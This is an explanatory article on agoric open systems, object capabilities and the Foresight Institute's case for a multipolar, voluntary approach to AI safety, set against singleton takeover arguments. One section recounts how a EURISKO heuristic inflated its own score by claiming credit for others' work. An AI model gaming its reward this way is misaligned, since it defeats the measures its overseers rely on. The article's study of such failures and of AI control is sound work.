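# Agoric Open Systems and Voluntary Cooperation as an Approach to AI Safety

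## Origins of the idea and the view it opposes

An agoric open system is a computer system whose parts belong to different parties with different goals, and whose programs own, price and trade the resources they use, such as processor time and storage. "Agoric" comes from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist, and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer and early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed the design in 1988. Over the following decades, they and other writers associated with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco, extended the idea to AI safety. They argue that people will be safest with advanced AI if many AI systems with many owners deal with humans and one another only by consent, under rules that secure software enforces. The main rival view, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, is that a single AI may come to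 dominate the world, so safety depends on giving it the right goals.

### The Foresight Institute

Christine Peterson and Drexler founded the institute in 1986, according to the Foresight Institute's *About* page. Some sources give 1987, including the Lifeboat Foundation's *Foresight Institute* page, where a description written in the institute's first person includes the phrase "our founding in 1987". The evidence for 1986 is stronger. A history by the Foresight Institute ties the founding to the publication of Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* in the spring of 1986, an older Foresight Institute press release also gives 1986, and the institute marked its fortieth anniversary in 2026. All of this evidence, for both years, originates with the institute.

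The Foresight Institute first focused on nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom with molecular machines. *1989*, the institute's account of its first conference, describes 150 invited participants, most of them chemists, physicists and computer scientists, meeting in Palo Alto that October. The economist Gordon Tullock assessed how the technology would affect the economy, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping the research open. The institute later took up computer security, and by late 1997 it was hosting weekly meetings on the subject at its office. It traces the phrase "open source" to one of those meetings.

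Peterson is now interim president. Allison Duettmann, who studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, joined in 2015. She ran the institute until October 2026, when she moved to its board, according to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann* profile. Miller is chief scientist of Agoric, a company that builds a platform for smart contracts (agreements carried out by software) and shares its name with the 1988 design. Bill Tulloh, the remaining member of the core group, has written with Miller on how programs should pass authority to one another.

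### The works, from 1986 to 2024

*Engines of Creation* was a popular book about two technologies that Drexler expected to reinforce each other: molecular manufacturing, and machine intelligence that automates engineering design. Much of the book concerned their dangers. Drexler thought local bans would fail, because commercial and military rivals would carry on and the work would move underground or offshore. He preferred open development by a large consortium. For defence, he proposed an "active shield", a deployed system that detects and stops attacks automatically. The book also contains an early form of the later argument about AI. Since institutions already control other institutions, Drexler reasoned, "AI systems can control AI systems".

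Miller and Drexler published three papers two years later. According to Agoric's summaries, *Markets and Computation* proposes markets as a model for computing, *Incentive Engineering* supplies algorithms for auctioning processor time and storage space, and *Comparative Ecology* compares evolutionary models in search of systems more competent than people could design directly. None of the summaries mentions AI safety, but the papers contributed the picture of software as a society of separately owned parts.

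A market inside a computer needs a way to protect property. Miller took up that problem in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). It treats programs as objects, self-contained units that interact only by sending messages. It controls what each object can do through capabilities, unforgeable references that both point to an object and give the holder permission to use it.

The application to AI safety appeared in full in 2017, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann. They looked for ways to reduce the risks of advanced nanotechnology and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI that exceeds human ability in all intellectual tasks. They wanted approaches that avoid central control, and they considered trustworthy computer security a precondition for all of them. They said they wanted to widen the discussion with a range of options,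 not to offer one coherent strategy.

The same three people then wrote a book, *Gaming the Future*. It was online at the newsletter site Substack by 2022, and that text has since changed. The institute's own press also issued a 182-page printed edition, and Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* page offers both. On 25 October 2024, Duettmann also posted a revision on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, calls this seven-chapter version much simplified. The account of the argument below is based on it.

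### One AI with the right goals

Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, used the name Friendly AI for a machine that reliably aims for what is good for people. His Friendly AI thesis is that safety depends on building such a machine before anyone builds an equally powerful unfriendly one. The philosopher Bostrom argued for this view at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Peterson and the other Foresight writers summarize the two men's view, chiefly Bostrom's, before arguing against it. Because they are opponents of the view and call their summary simplified, it is safest to read it as the position they believe they are answering.

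The reasoning starts from how quickly AI might pass the human level. It might do so gradually, with many parties developing it side by side. Or there might be a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to dominance that is too fast for others to respond to. The system that made the jump would become a singleton, a single agent or organization with decisive control over the world. Its goal would then determine what happens, and nobody would be strong enough to correct a mistake in that goal.

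Bostrom's best-known illustration of how easy it could be to make a mistake is an AI whose designers tell it to maximize the number of paperclips. It does exactly that, turning most of the matter in the solar system, including people, into paperclips. The story requires neither malice nor a malfunction, so the remedy has to lie in the goal itself. The central task becomes value alignment, which means making an AI want outcomes that are good for humans. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that "our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems."

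The task quickly raises philosophical questions, a predicament Bostrom calls "philosophy with a deadline". Present human wishes are confused and often short-sighted, so Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that the AI should be guided by what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He later described a less ambitious project, a "Task AI" with narrower powers, and called even that "insanely difficult".

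Peterson and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that a hard takeoff is more likely and more dangerous than a slow one, and they agree with Yudkowsky about the difficulty. But they object to the aim of a single ruling AI, which they write would be a benevolent dictator at best. They borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's point that political thought advanced once people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be one ruler at all. They want a multipolar world, in which many agents hold power and none can dominate the rest. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?* episode, Duettmann added that values have developed through different groups trying different things, and that one actor in stable control of the world could stop that development.

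### The Foresight argument in six steps

Pareto-preferred changes are the argument's measure of progress. Such a change leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is how highly party *i* rates situation *x*, then a change from *x* to *y* is Pareto-preferred when *u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every party and *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for at least one. The test doesn't require weighing one party's gain against another's loss, so the parties need no common scale of value.

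Suppose Ann would sell her bicycle for anything above $30, Ben would pay up to $80, and they agree on $50. By their own valuations, Ann gains $20 and Ben gains $30. The sale is a voluntary interaction, meaning that it happens only if every participant agrees to it, expecting to gain. If nobody else is affected, it is also Pareto-preferred. If Ben wants the bicycle to block a neighbour's gate, the sale is still voluntary but not Pareto-preferred, because it leaves the neighbour worse off. The Foresight writers allow for this difference and claim only that voluntary interactions tend, imperfectly, in Pareto-preferred directions.

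With that in hand, the argument of the 2017 paper and the book runs as follows.

1. Civilization is already a superintelligence. Miller and Drexler imagined in 1988 a box with a window, through which an experimenter passes problems and offers rewards. A box of algae and fish solves very few problems. One with a person inside solves more, and one that holds an entire industrial civilization solves vastly more again. By this measure the intelligence that matters is that of the whole, in which humans and machines both take part.

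2. This superintelligence serves human wants tolerably well, although it has no goal of its own. People, firms and programs get most things by making requests that others are free to refuse. Norms, laws and institutions have made such dealings steadily more elaborate, and the result is a drift in Pareto-preferred directions. Peterson and colleagues call the drift a tropism, the biologist's word for the way a plant grows towards light.

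3. No designed goal would clearly do better. Philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what people should want, and the technology will probably arrive before they settle it. If one system did displace the present order, it is unlikely that the goal it carried would be the benevolent one.

4. AI should therefore join civilization as many systems, which different parties deploy at the same time for different ends. This is meant to cover a hard takeoff as well. Anyone who hopes to choose the first AGI's goal already assumes that humans can shape what it does, and people with that much influence could use it to spread the technology among many owners and so prevent a takeover.

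5. Rules of consent hold only where something enforces them, and among programs that means secure computers. AIs will find and exploit the flaws in today's systems. Society must replace those foundations before AGI arrives, and it can, because a proof that a system is secure does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is.

6. Humans must still have something to offer. Exchange serves those who bring skill or capital to it, and once machines outdo people at all work, skill will earn little. People will then need capital, and society should arrange for them to have it in good time.

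Peterson and colleagues aim to avoid the worst outcomes without trying to reach the best one, an approach they call "depessimizing." Their model is the United States Constitution. They say its drafters wanted above all to prevent tyranny, and so set the parts of government against each other.

Of the six claims, only the one about secure foundations relies on a mathematical result, the machine-checked security proof for the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Even that proof assumes an accurate model of the underlying hardware, as the 2017 paper notes. The other five claims are supported by history, economics, and an analogy between AI systems and the large institutions that people already live with.

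### Foresight's programmes in 2025 and 2026

The institute now funds work on the idea. For its fortieth anniversary it set up centres in San Francisco and Berlin, which offer funding, office space, community and computing power to projects on AI for science and safety, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*. The institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page gives the 2017 paper's reason in newer terms, saying that today's AI ecosystem "risks centralizing compute, talent, and decision-making power". Opportunity Desk (2025) listed an early call that closed on 31 December 2025. A later listing, Effective Altruism's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, gives a deadline of 31 May 2026 and grants that typically start at $10,000. The grant directory fundsforNGOs puts the largest grants at $100,000 and the yearly total at about $3 million.

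The Foresight Institute's first funding area is AI for security. It wants defence systems that improve themselves, in which AI finds vulnerabilities, writes formal proofs and attacks its own side's software to harden it. The next areas are private AI, decentralized cooperation and epistemics (tools for finding out what is true). These follow fairly directly from the argument. Neurotechnology, longevity research and molecular nanotechnology share the same budget but belong to the institute's wider interests. In the longer run, the institute hopes for a worldwide network of independent centres, led by other people and able to share computing power and talent, so that the programme itself would have the decentralized form it recommends for AI.

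Alongside the grants, a programme called Secure AI supports people who use computer science and cryptography to improve cooperation "across humans and ultimately AIs". A yearly prize for usable security honours Norm Hardy, a pioneer of capability-based operating systems. In 2026 Duettmann gave a talk titled *Sovereign Compute Starts at Home* at a workshop on "secure and sovereign AI".

Duettmann also connects the work to "d/acc", a programme that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, set out in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential; "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up protective technologies ahead of those that help attackers, without handing control to a central authority. Duettmann said she posted the revised *Gaming the Future* because it explores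 many of the d/acc community's themes in depth and explains the background to Foresight's AI grants. The book was online before Buterin's essay appeared, so she recognized the similarity afterwards. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, she described d/acc as a way to build protection into decentralized development from the start, and conceded that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short run.

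## How a market among programs works

Miller and Drexler designed their 1988 market for ordinary software. Computers were becoming more varied and more closely connected, and Miller and Drexler expected that no central scheduler could sensibly divide memory and processor time among thousands of programs by different authors. They therefore proposed that programs should buy these resources. They worked out detailed algorithms for the lowest layer of the market, where programs buy processor time and storage. The upper layers, where programs negotiate, build reputations and evolve, are closer to a sketch.

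### The chain of payments

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes a system in which every machine has an owner, who charges objects for the memory and processor time they use. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves and may add a royalty for its author, so the person at the end of the chain pays for everything.

Suppose a user asks a report-writing program for a chart, and the program calls a statistics object. The statistics object uses 2 cents of processor time, adds a 1-cent royalty and charges 3 cents. The report program pays that, uses 1 cent of processor time, adds its own 1-cent royalty and charges the user 5 cents. Machine owners receive 3 cents and authors receive 2. If the user owns the machine and wrote both programs, all the money comes back to her. The accounting then takes a little computing time, and the prices show her where her machine's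 resources go.

Programmers don't need to think much about payment. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), the companion paper on algorithms, calls the object that makes a request the client and the object that serves it the consultant. Each request carries access to the client's expense account, and the consultant draws on that account while it works. To limit spending, a client can open a new account, put a fixed sum in it and send access to that account instead. The work may then stop partway through when the money runs out.

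Charging for each use would also change how people sell software. Someone who builds a simple program out of five sophisticated ones, each sold by the copy, has to charge at least the sum of the five licences, even to a customer who will run it only twice. If the five programs were sold per use instead, that customer would pay for just two runs. But charging per use fails if users can copy the software and run it for free. *Markets and Computation* therefore suggests keeping programs on physically secure remote machines, or in a sealed "opaque box" on the user's desk that erases its decryption key if anyone tampers with it. The remote option resembles the way companies now sell cloud software.

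### Auctioning processor time

Many operating systems share a processor by giving each running process a turn, a method called round-robin scheduling. It works badly when the processes belong to people with different interests. If two processes each get half the turns and one of them starts eight copies of itself, its owner gets nine of every ten turns. An auction removes that advantage because every turn costs money.

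The obvious auction, in which each slice of processor time goes to the highest bidder, can permanently shut out a process, because a process needs processor time to raise its bid. If the going price stays above its first offer, it never runs. Drexler and Miller compare this to auctioning wake-up pills to a sleeping crowd.

The solution is a bid that rises automatically. The auction house keeps several "escalators", each of which raises the bids on it at a fixed rate, and a process chooses an escalator and a starting bid. Suppose competition keeps the price of a slice of processor time at about 12 cents. A process with a fixed bid of 5 cents never runs, but one that starts from zero on an escalator rising 1 cent per slice reaches the price after about twelve slices. If it rejoins at zero after each run, it gets about one slice in twelve. On an escalator rising 3 cents per slice, it gets about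 one in four. In general, if the price is *P* and bids rise by *R* per slice, such a process gets roughly *R*/*P* of the processor's time.

The winner pays the second-highest bid, so it makes sense to bid what the time is worth. A process that values a time slice at 10 cents and faces a best rival bid of 7 wins by bidding 10 and pays 7. If it bid less, it would either still pay 7 or lose the slice. Bidding more than 10 would change the result only if a rival also bid more than 10, and the process would then pay more than the slice is worth to it. In laboratory experiments with human bidders, such auctions led to efficient markets.

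The escalators also ensure that a process with enough money eventually runs. The auction house caps starting bids, so once a bid on the fastest escalator has passed the cap, no later bid can get ahead of it, and only a finite number of earlier bids can still be higher. If every process bids zero on the fastest escalator, the auction behaves exactly like round-robin scheduling, so programmers who don't care about prices can keep the scheduling they are used to. The auction adds little work, since placing a bid takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of bids already on that escalator.

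### Renting storage

Programs called landlords rent out storage. A landlord ranks requests for space by the price offered and fills them from highest to lowest until one doesn't fit. The price offered in that request becomes the rent for every tenant in the next period. Drexler and Miller cap each request at about 1% of the machine's storage, so the unfilled space can't exceed that amount. Tenants pay in advance, and the landlord evicts those who can't pay.

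Popular objects can cover the rent from their fees. Objects that are valuable but almost never used, such as a program that contains plans for responding to an asteroid strike, charge their clients a retainer, a regular payment for staying available. An object that nobody uses or retains runs out of money and loses its space. This eviction serves as garbage collection, the process by which a computer reclaims memory that no running program needs.

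Rent solves a problem that ordinary garbage collection handles poorly. Suppose three objects on three companies' machines refer to each other in a circle, and no outside program needs any of them. Each machine keeps its object because an object on another machine refers to it. The companies could discover the waste by moving all three objects onto one machine, but that would expose their contents to a company the others may not trust. If the objects have to pay rent, they can stay where they are. The circle has no outside income, so it eventually can't pay, and the machines can reclaim the storage.

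Retainer fees create a free-rider problem, because when several clients need the same object, each benefits if the others pay to keep it alive. Drexler and Miller propose a solution they call the dividend algorithm. Each client gives the object an estimate of how many times it will use the service, and the object divides the retainer fee in proportion to these estimates. If the fee is *F* and client *i* estimates *N*ᵢ uses, that client pays *F* × *N*ᵢ/Σ*N*. Every later use carries a surcharge of *F*/Σ*N*, which the object returns to the clients in proportion to what they paid in.

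In their example, the fee is $10, one client will use the object five times, and the other clients will use it five times in total. If the others report their five uses truthfully, the formulas give the following results for the first client.

| Uses the client reports | Fee paid now | Surcharges on its five uses | Dividends received | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
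| 5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 10 | $6.67 | $3.33 | $4.44 | $5.56 |

A client pays least by answering honestly, and one that accounts for half the use then pays half the fee. This result is derived, but it has an exception. A client can gain by misreporting if the other clients misreport and it knows which way their errors run and how their use compares with its own. Drexler and Miller think few clients would know this much.

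The storage scheme has weaknesses. An object that keeps the dividend accounts has a financial reason to embezzle from them, and the arithmetic protects clients only if the object follows the algorithm. Drexler and Miller suggest that programming environments supply standard, recognizable objects for this job. They also provide an emergency procedure in which an object that can't raise its rent sends alerts along the chain of clients until one pays. If the messages travel too slowly, the landlord may evict an object that somebody needed. Drexler and Miller include code for this procedure and note that nobody had run it. They describe the storage algorithms as having substantially more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, and recommend them only for large, long-lived objects.

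### Prices as information

Once memory and processor time have prices, an object can make decisions that a system designer would otherwise have to make for it. One is whether to cache a result, that is, to store it so that it needn't be computed again. The rule in *Markets and Computation* is to store the result when

storage cost per hour < requests per hour × cost of recomputing it.

If a result costs 2 cents to recompute and is requested 30 times an hour, storing it saves 60 cents an hour. The object should keep the result if the memory it occupies costs 40 cents an hour. If demand for memory pushes the rent up to 70 cents, the object should delete the result and recompute it on request. If the price of processor time then rises by 50%, recomputing costs 3 cents, storage saves 90 cents an hour, and the object should store the result again. This rule leaves out the cost of making the decision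 and requires a forecast of future requests.

The object in this example doesn't need to find out why memory became scarce. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about markets. Knowledge of what people need and what they could do without is scattered among them, and no planner can gather it all, but a price condenses the relevant part into a number anyone can act on. Miller and Drexler apply this to software. The programmers who wrote thousands of programs know which of their tasks are urgent and which could run just as well on a slower machine, while an operating system's designer can only write general rules.

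Miller and Drexler illustrate the drawback of general rules with Enterprise, a scheduler by Thomas Malone and colleagues that let computers bid for tasks but used no prices. Suppose a high-priority theorem prover and a low-priority fluid simulation compete for the better of two machines, which has special hardware that would speed up the simulation enormously but the theorem prover only a little. Enterprise gives that machine to the theorem prover because it has higher priority. In a market, the simulation would offer very little for the slower machine, so its price would fall until it was the better deal for the theorem prover.

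Trading has its own costs, because it requires advertising, negotiation, accounting and some basis for trust. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist: inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction instead. Among programs, an overhead of a tenth of a cent would wipe out the gain from a trade that saves a twentieth of a cent, but would hardly matter for one that saves a dollar. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small objects to group together into the software equivalent of firms, with conventional planning within each group and trade between groups. They left competition to determine how large the groups should be.

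Experiments suggest that even programs as simple as those of 1988 could trade. Miller and Drexler point to work by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people exchanged abstract tokens using only bids and acceptances. Prices quickly approached the level that economic theory predicts. Spencer Star then ran similar auctions among software traders with simple decision rules and achieved comparable efficiency. These results support the claim that simple traders can find a price, but not the more ambitious parts of the design, because the participants traded identical tokens and did not have to judge whether a seller was honest.

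### Business agents and reputation

A small program can't be expected to negotiate well with larger and possibly malicious ones, so in the 1988 design it uses a business agent, an object that makes trading decisions for others. Many clients share each agent, which keeps each client's cost low.

An agent might, for example, help a program choose a lookup table, a structure for finding stored items by name. Programmers can build such tables in several ways that give the same answers but use different amounts of time and memory. The program would ask an agent for a table, much as a house buyer goes to an estate agent. The agent could supply a trial version, record how the program uses it and then switch to a better one. The inventor of a new kind of table could pay agents to test it. Programs written before the invention would then benefit without changes to their code.

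Miller and Drexler give each object, when it is created, a fixed agent that chooses among other competing agents. Fixing this selector avoids an endless regress in which each choice of agent requires another agent to make it. Objects whose selectors choose badly will tend to lose business and disappear.

Buyers depend on reputation to choose sellers well. Miller and Drexler call a reputation system negative if buyers avoid sellers with bad records, and positive if they look for sellers with good ones. Negative systems fail where new identities are easy to create, because a program can cheat its customers, abandon its name and return with a clean record. Positive systems give it no reason to do so, because a new name has no value until its owner has earned some trust. They require only that nobody can use another's name, which cryptography can ensure.

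Positive reputation puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no record. They can post a bond, a sum that they forfeit if they perform badly. Suppose a seller could gain $20 by cheating and has posted $50. If a cheat loses the bond with probability *p*, cheating costs 50*p* dollars on average, so it becomes unprofitable once *p* exceeds 40%. Both sides must trust a third party to hold the money and a third party, possibly the same one, to judge the work. The buyer can then rely on a known judge instead of an unknown seller, but bonds work only for services whose quality somebody can judge.

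Reputation services could sell the information that buyers need. A service would buy from sellers anonymously and publish what it found, as restaurant critics do. Sellers couldn't tell the service from an ordinary customer, so they would have a reason to treat everyone well.

Malone thought that much of this apparatus might be unnecessary, since programmers could write programs that don't take advantage of one another. Miller and Drexler replied that this could work for programs by a single author or team. In an open system, however, programmers have conflicting interests, and some software may evolve under no pressure except market success. A design that assumes honest participants is safe only within something like a single firm. The later argument about AI also assumes that some participants will cheat if they can.

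### Why market rules might favour cooperators

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), the remaining paper of the three, covers what kind of behaviour would spread in such a market. Miller and Drexler call any set of evolving things that interact under common rules an ecosystem. They look for each ecosystem's evolutionarily stable strategy, one that newcomers with a different strategy can't displace once it has become dominant.

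The approach starts from a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Programs met in pairs and repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each program earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. But in games averaging 200 rounds, the winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move.

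Miller and Drexler ran their own simulation with TIT FOR TAT, "suckers" who always cooperate and "con men" who always defect. The con men flourished by exploiting the suckers, then died out once no suckers were left. Over 200 rounds, two TIT FOR TAT players earn 600 points each and two con men earn 200 each. When the two types meet, the con man gets 204 and TIT FOR TAT gets 199. In a population of only these two types, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, TIT FOR TAT therefore has the higher average score once it makes up more than about one player in 400.

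TIT FOR TAT's victory may not last. Once the con men are gone, suckers score exactly as well as TIT FOR TAT, so nothing in the game keeps their numbers down. If suckers became common enough by chance, cheating would score well again.

Biological ecosystems and markets reward different behaviour because their rules differ. An animal can get food by force, so evolution produces what Miller and Drexler call "teeth and armor". Even plants waste effort on rivalry. Trees build tall trunks mainly to take light from their neighbours, though plants that cooperated could stay low and capture the same light. In an idealized market, secure software makes theft impossible, so an object can obtain another's goods only by offering something in return. Fraud remains possible and would at first be profitable. But careful buyers would then do better than careless ones. As careful buyers multiplied, fraudulent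 sellers would lose their customers, so the strategy that survives is to be "productive and wary".

Miller and Drexler also claim that predation dominates nature as a whole and that cooperation dominates markets. Their evidence is that ecology textbooks map food webs while economics textbooks map networks of trade. They acknowledge that this isn't proof and call many of the paper's conclusions initial hypotheses. The argument about the idealized market is stronger, but much of its conclusion comes from the premise that nobody can use force. It supports the claim that rules of this kind favour cooperators where something enforces them, but gives no reason to expect the same among programs able to break the rules. The paper also leaves unsolved the problems of fraud, monopoly, economy-wide slumps and public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid.

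### The EURISKO parasite

Their best evidence that the rules matter comes from Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an AI program that misbehaved. It was a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring subjects such as war games and chip design. Some heuristics created and judged others. Each had an "interestingness" score, and those with higher scores got more processing time.

During one run of EURISKO, a heuristic reached the maximum score without doing anything useful. Whenever the system judged another heuristic interesting, it added its own name to that heuristic's list of creators and so shared the credit. AI researchers would now call this reward hacking. Lenat reported that long runs consistently fell into unproductive loops. He limited the problem by adjusting the rules by hand and protecting some of the judging heuristics from change.

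Miller and Drexler objected that the protected part of the system could no longer improve. Protecting only some of the judges wouldn't help, because heuristics could still reward one another in a ring. They blamed the score, which the system could create from nothing, and proposed to replace it with money that heuristics could transfer but not make. Suppose three heuristics hold 30 credits between them and each pays 1 credit per round for processing. They can pay one another as much as they like, but without outside customers they will be bankrupt in ten rounds, even if no one recognizes them as parasites.

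The rule that programs cannot create money eliminates only those parasites that earn nothing from outside the system. A heuristic that persuades a user to pay for worthless results will prosper, and only the user's own judgement protects against it. Miller and Drexler intend human customers to be the final source of funds, so the system would become good at whatever those customers pay for.

### What people built

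Miller and Drexler thought the lack of any implementation might count against their idea, but they offered several explanations for it. Better programming tools had allowed small teams to manage ever larger programs, so the need for a market wasn't pressing. In small systems, a market's overhead outweighs its benefits. And the large research networks of the time served universities and government, where people shared software to build their reputations. Miller and Drexler expected demand for markets to grow as networks grew and as automatic programming systems with a limited ability to plan arrived. Networks have since grown enormously, but common operating systems still don't auction processor time, so lack of scale probably isn't the whole explanation.

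Some limited markets existed. Ivan Sutherland had described a paper-based auction for time on a shared computer. Users bid with tokens, and higher-priority users received more tokens. They could not trade the tokens or lower a bid.

The most direct test of the ideas in the 1988 papers was Spawn, which Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) called the first implementation of a distributed computational economy. Spawn sold idle time on a network of workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next block of time, and the winner paid the second-highest bid and had sole use of the machine for that block. The main customers were large simulations that could split into many parallel tasks. When a task split, its funds were divided among the parts, so a program couldn't gain purchasing power by copying itself. Programs used prices to decide when to use more machines or fewer.

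Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that price-based methods can work effectively in a real distributed system, and that funding worked well as a form of priority. They also cautioned that programs act far faster than people and may be much more alike, whereas people's wide differences in opinion and decision-making may help stabilize human economies. Earlier studies of computational ecosystems had found large oscillations and chaotic behaviour. Spawn sold only processor time, so its result supports the bottom layer of the 1988 design but doesn't test the reputation services or evolving strategies.

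Later work varied the mechanism. In a system called WALRAS, agents stated how much they would buy at each possible price, and the system calculated a price that balanced supply and demand. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposed a market for mobile agents, programs that move from machine to machine. Agents would buy computing resources from their hosts with a scarce currency, so an agent's limited money would also limit its ability to overload a host. The paper observed that few mobile-agent applications communicated with agents from competing users, although promoters advertised the technology as a basis for both cooperation and competition. Miller moved towards the legal side of the market, and Agoric lists his later papers on financial instruments built from capabilities and on electronic rights in JavaScript.

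Language models let researchers study trade at a higher level, where agents describe what they want and haggle over it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, has AI agents act for consumers and businesses. The agents search for trading partners, make inquiries, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. Because the consumers and businesses are synthetic, researchers can measure how much each side gains and compare the results with ideal behaviour and with markets that don't use agents. They can also test how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias, which bears directly on the 1988 argument that wary buyers will drive out dishonest sellers. In that argument, wariness spreads because careless buyers lose money and disappear. But agents that run on the same few language models could share a weakness, and a seller who found it could exploit many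 of them before the careless buyers were driven out.

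## How object capabilities limit what a program can do

The market proposed in 1988 works only if programs can't take what they are meant to buy. But ordinary operating systems mostly set boundaries between people rather than between programs. A program usually gets all the permissions of the person who starts it.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) illustrates the problem with the card game Solitaire. The game needs some processor time and memory, a window, the player's clicks and one file for her scores. On all the widely used systems of the time, it could also search her email, install a back door and delete any file she could. Even if the game's author is honest, an attacker who takes control of the game through a bug gains all of that power.

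The remedy is least authority, the rule that a program or agent gets only the access its task needs. This rule is hard to follow if someone has to decide on the access in advance. A browser can run Solitaire with no access to the player's files, but then the game can't save a score. An administrator could list the files the game may use, but wouldn't know which one the player will choose. A request therefore has to include the access needed to carry it out, and object capabilities provide a way to do this.

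### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy became convinced that capabilities were necessary after an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story with minor details changed.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

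None of the obvious repairs worked. Tymshare couldn't block the compiler from writing in other directories, because users had good reasons to ask for that. Blocking only debugging output to SYSX would also have been wrong, because some users might have had legitimate access to files there. A check for the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that switched a program between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

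He blamed the way the compiler received its authority. The compiler acted for both the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one's authority to use when it opened a file. A name such as "the billing file in SYSX" identifies a file without showing that the person who supplied the name may write to it.

A capability both identifies a resource and grants access to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file, and the user passes it one for the debugging output. A user who has no capability to the billing file can't pass one, even if he knows the file's name. The compiler doesn't need to check the user's permissions, because it writes statistics through one capability and debugging output through the other.

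In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a formal model to prove that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different. Some computer scientists had regarded capabilities as just another way to record who may use what.

### Copying a file with two references

Two Unix commands show how much the choice between names and references matters. Both copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

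- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes `cp` two pieces of text, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". `cp` then has to look up and open the files with those names itself. Since the user might type any two names, `cp` needs permission to read and write every file she could name.

In the second command, the shell looks up the names and opens the files. It then gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files. One allows reading from foo.txt and the other allows writing to bar.txt, so `cat` doesn't need the file names.

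Suppose the user has 10,000 files and an attacker has tampered with the copying program. If the system enforced least authority, the two designs would compare as follows.

| | Passing names | Passing references |
|---|---|---|
| The program receives | Two pieces of text | Read access to foo.txt and write access to bar.txt |
| Access it needs for the job | All 10,000 files | Two files |
| Damage a tampered version could do | Read, alter or erase any of the files | Write the wrong contents to bar.txt |

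Unix doesn't enforce the smaller limit. Both commands run with all the user's authority, so a tampered `cat` could ignore its two references and open other files by name. Miller concludes that securing such a system mostly means removing the ability to open files by name, since passing references already works. He says the same of many programming languages, where a caller normally passes a reference to an object and the caller's name for it doesn't matter to the recipient.

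### The rules of access

*Markets and Computation* gives three ways for an object A to gain access to an object B:

1. A's creator already had access to B and gave it to A when creating it.
2. An object that already had access to B sent it to A in a message.
3. A created B.

For Bob to gain access to Carol by the second rule, a third object, Alice, must hold references to both and send Bob the one to Carol. Bob can't gain access by using Carol's name or guessing Carol's memory address. Besides the three rules, Miller allows for references that exist when the system starts.

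Two groups of objects can never become connected if they have no references between them and no outside object has references to both. If a single object links the groups, everything that passes between them depends on what that object does. A programmer can therefore check possible routes for harm by drawing the objects as points and the references as arrows.

These limits hold only if the programming language prevents programs from bypassing them. C++ doesn't, because a program can turn an ordinary number into a memory address and use it as a reference, and neither does Java, because its changeable global variables let two objects communicate without either holding a reference to the other. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) describes a restricted version of JavaScript that prevents such bypasses, partly by making everything reachable through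 global variables unchangeable.

Programs on different machines have no shared operating system to guarantee that references are unforgeable, so the references have to be unguessable instead. A remote reference can be a web address that ends in a long random string, which people can learn only from someone who already knows it. The rules of access still roughly apply, but anyone who steals a copy of the address also gets the access.

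### Narrowing, revoking and passing on access

A plain reference gives its holder full and permanent use of an object. To grant less access, a programmer puts another object between the holder and the original. If Bob should be able to read Carol's records but not change them, Alice gives him a reference to a small object that forwards read requests and rejects everything else.

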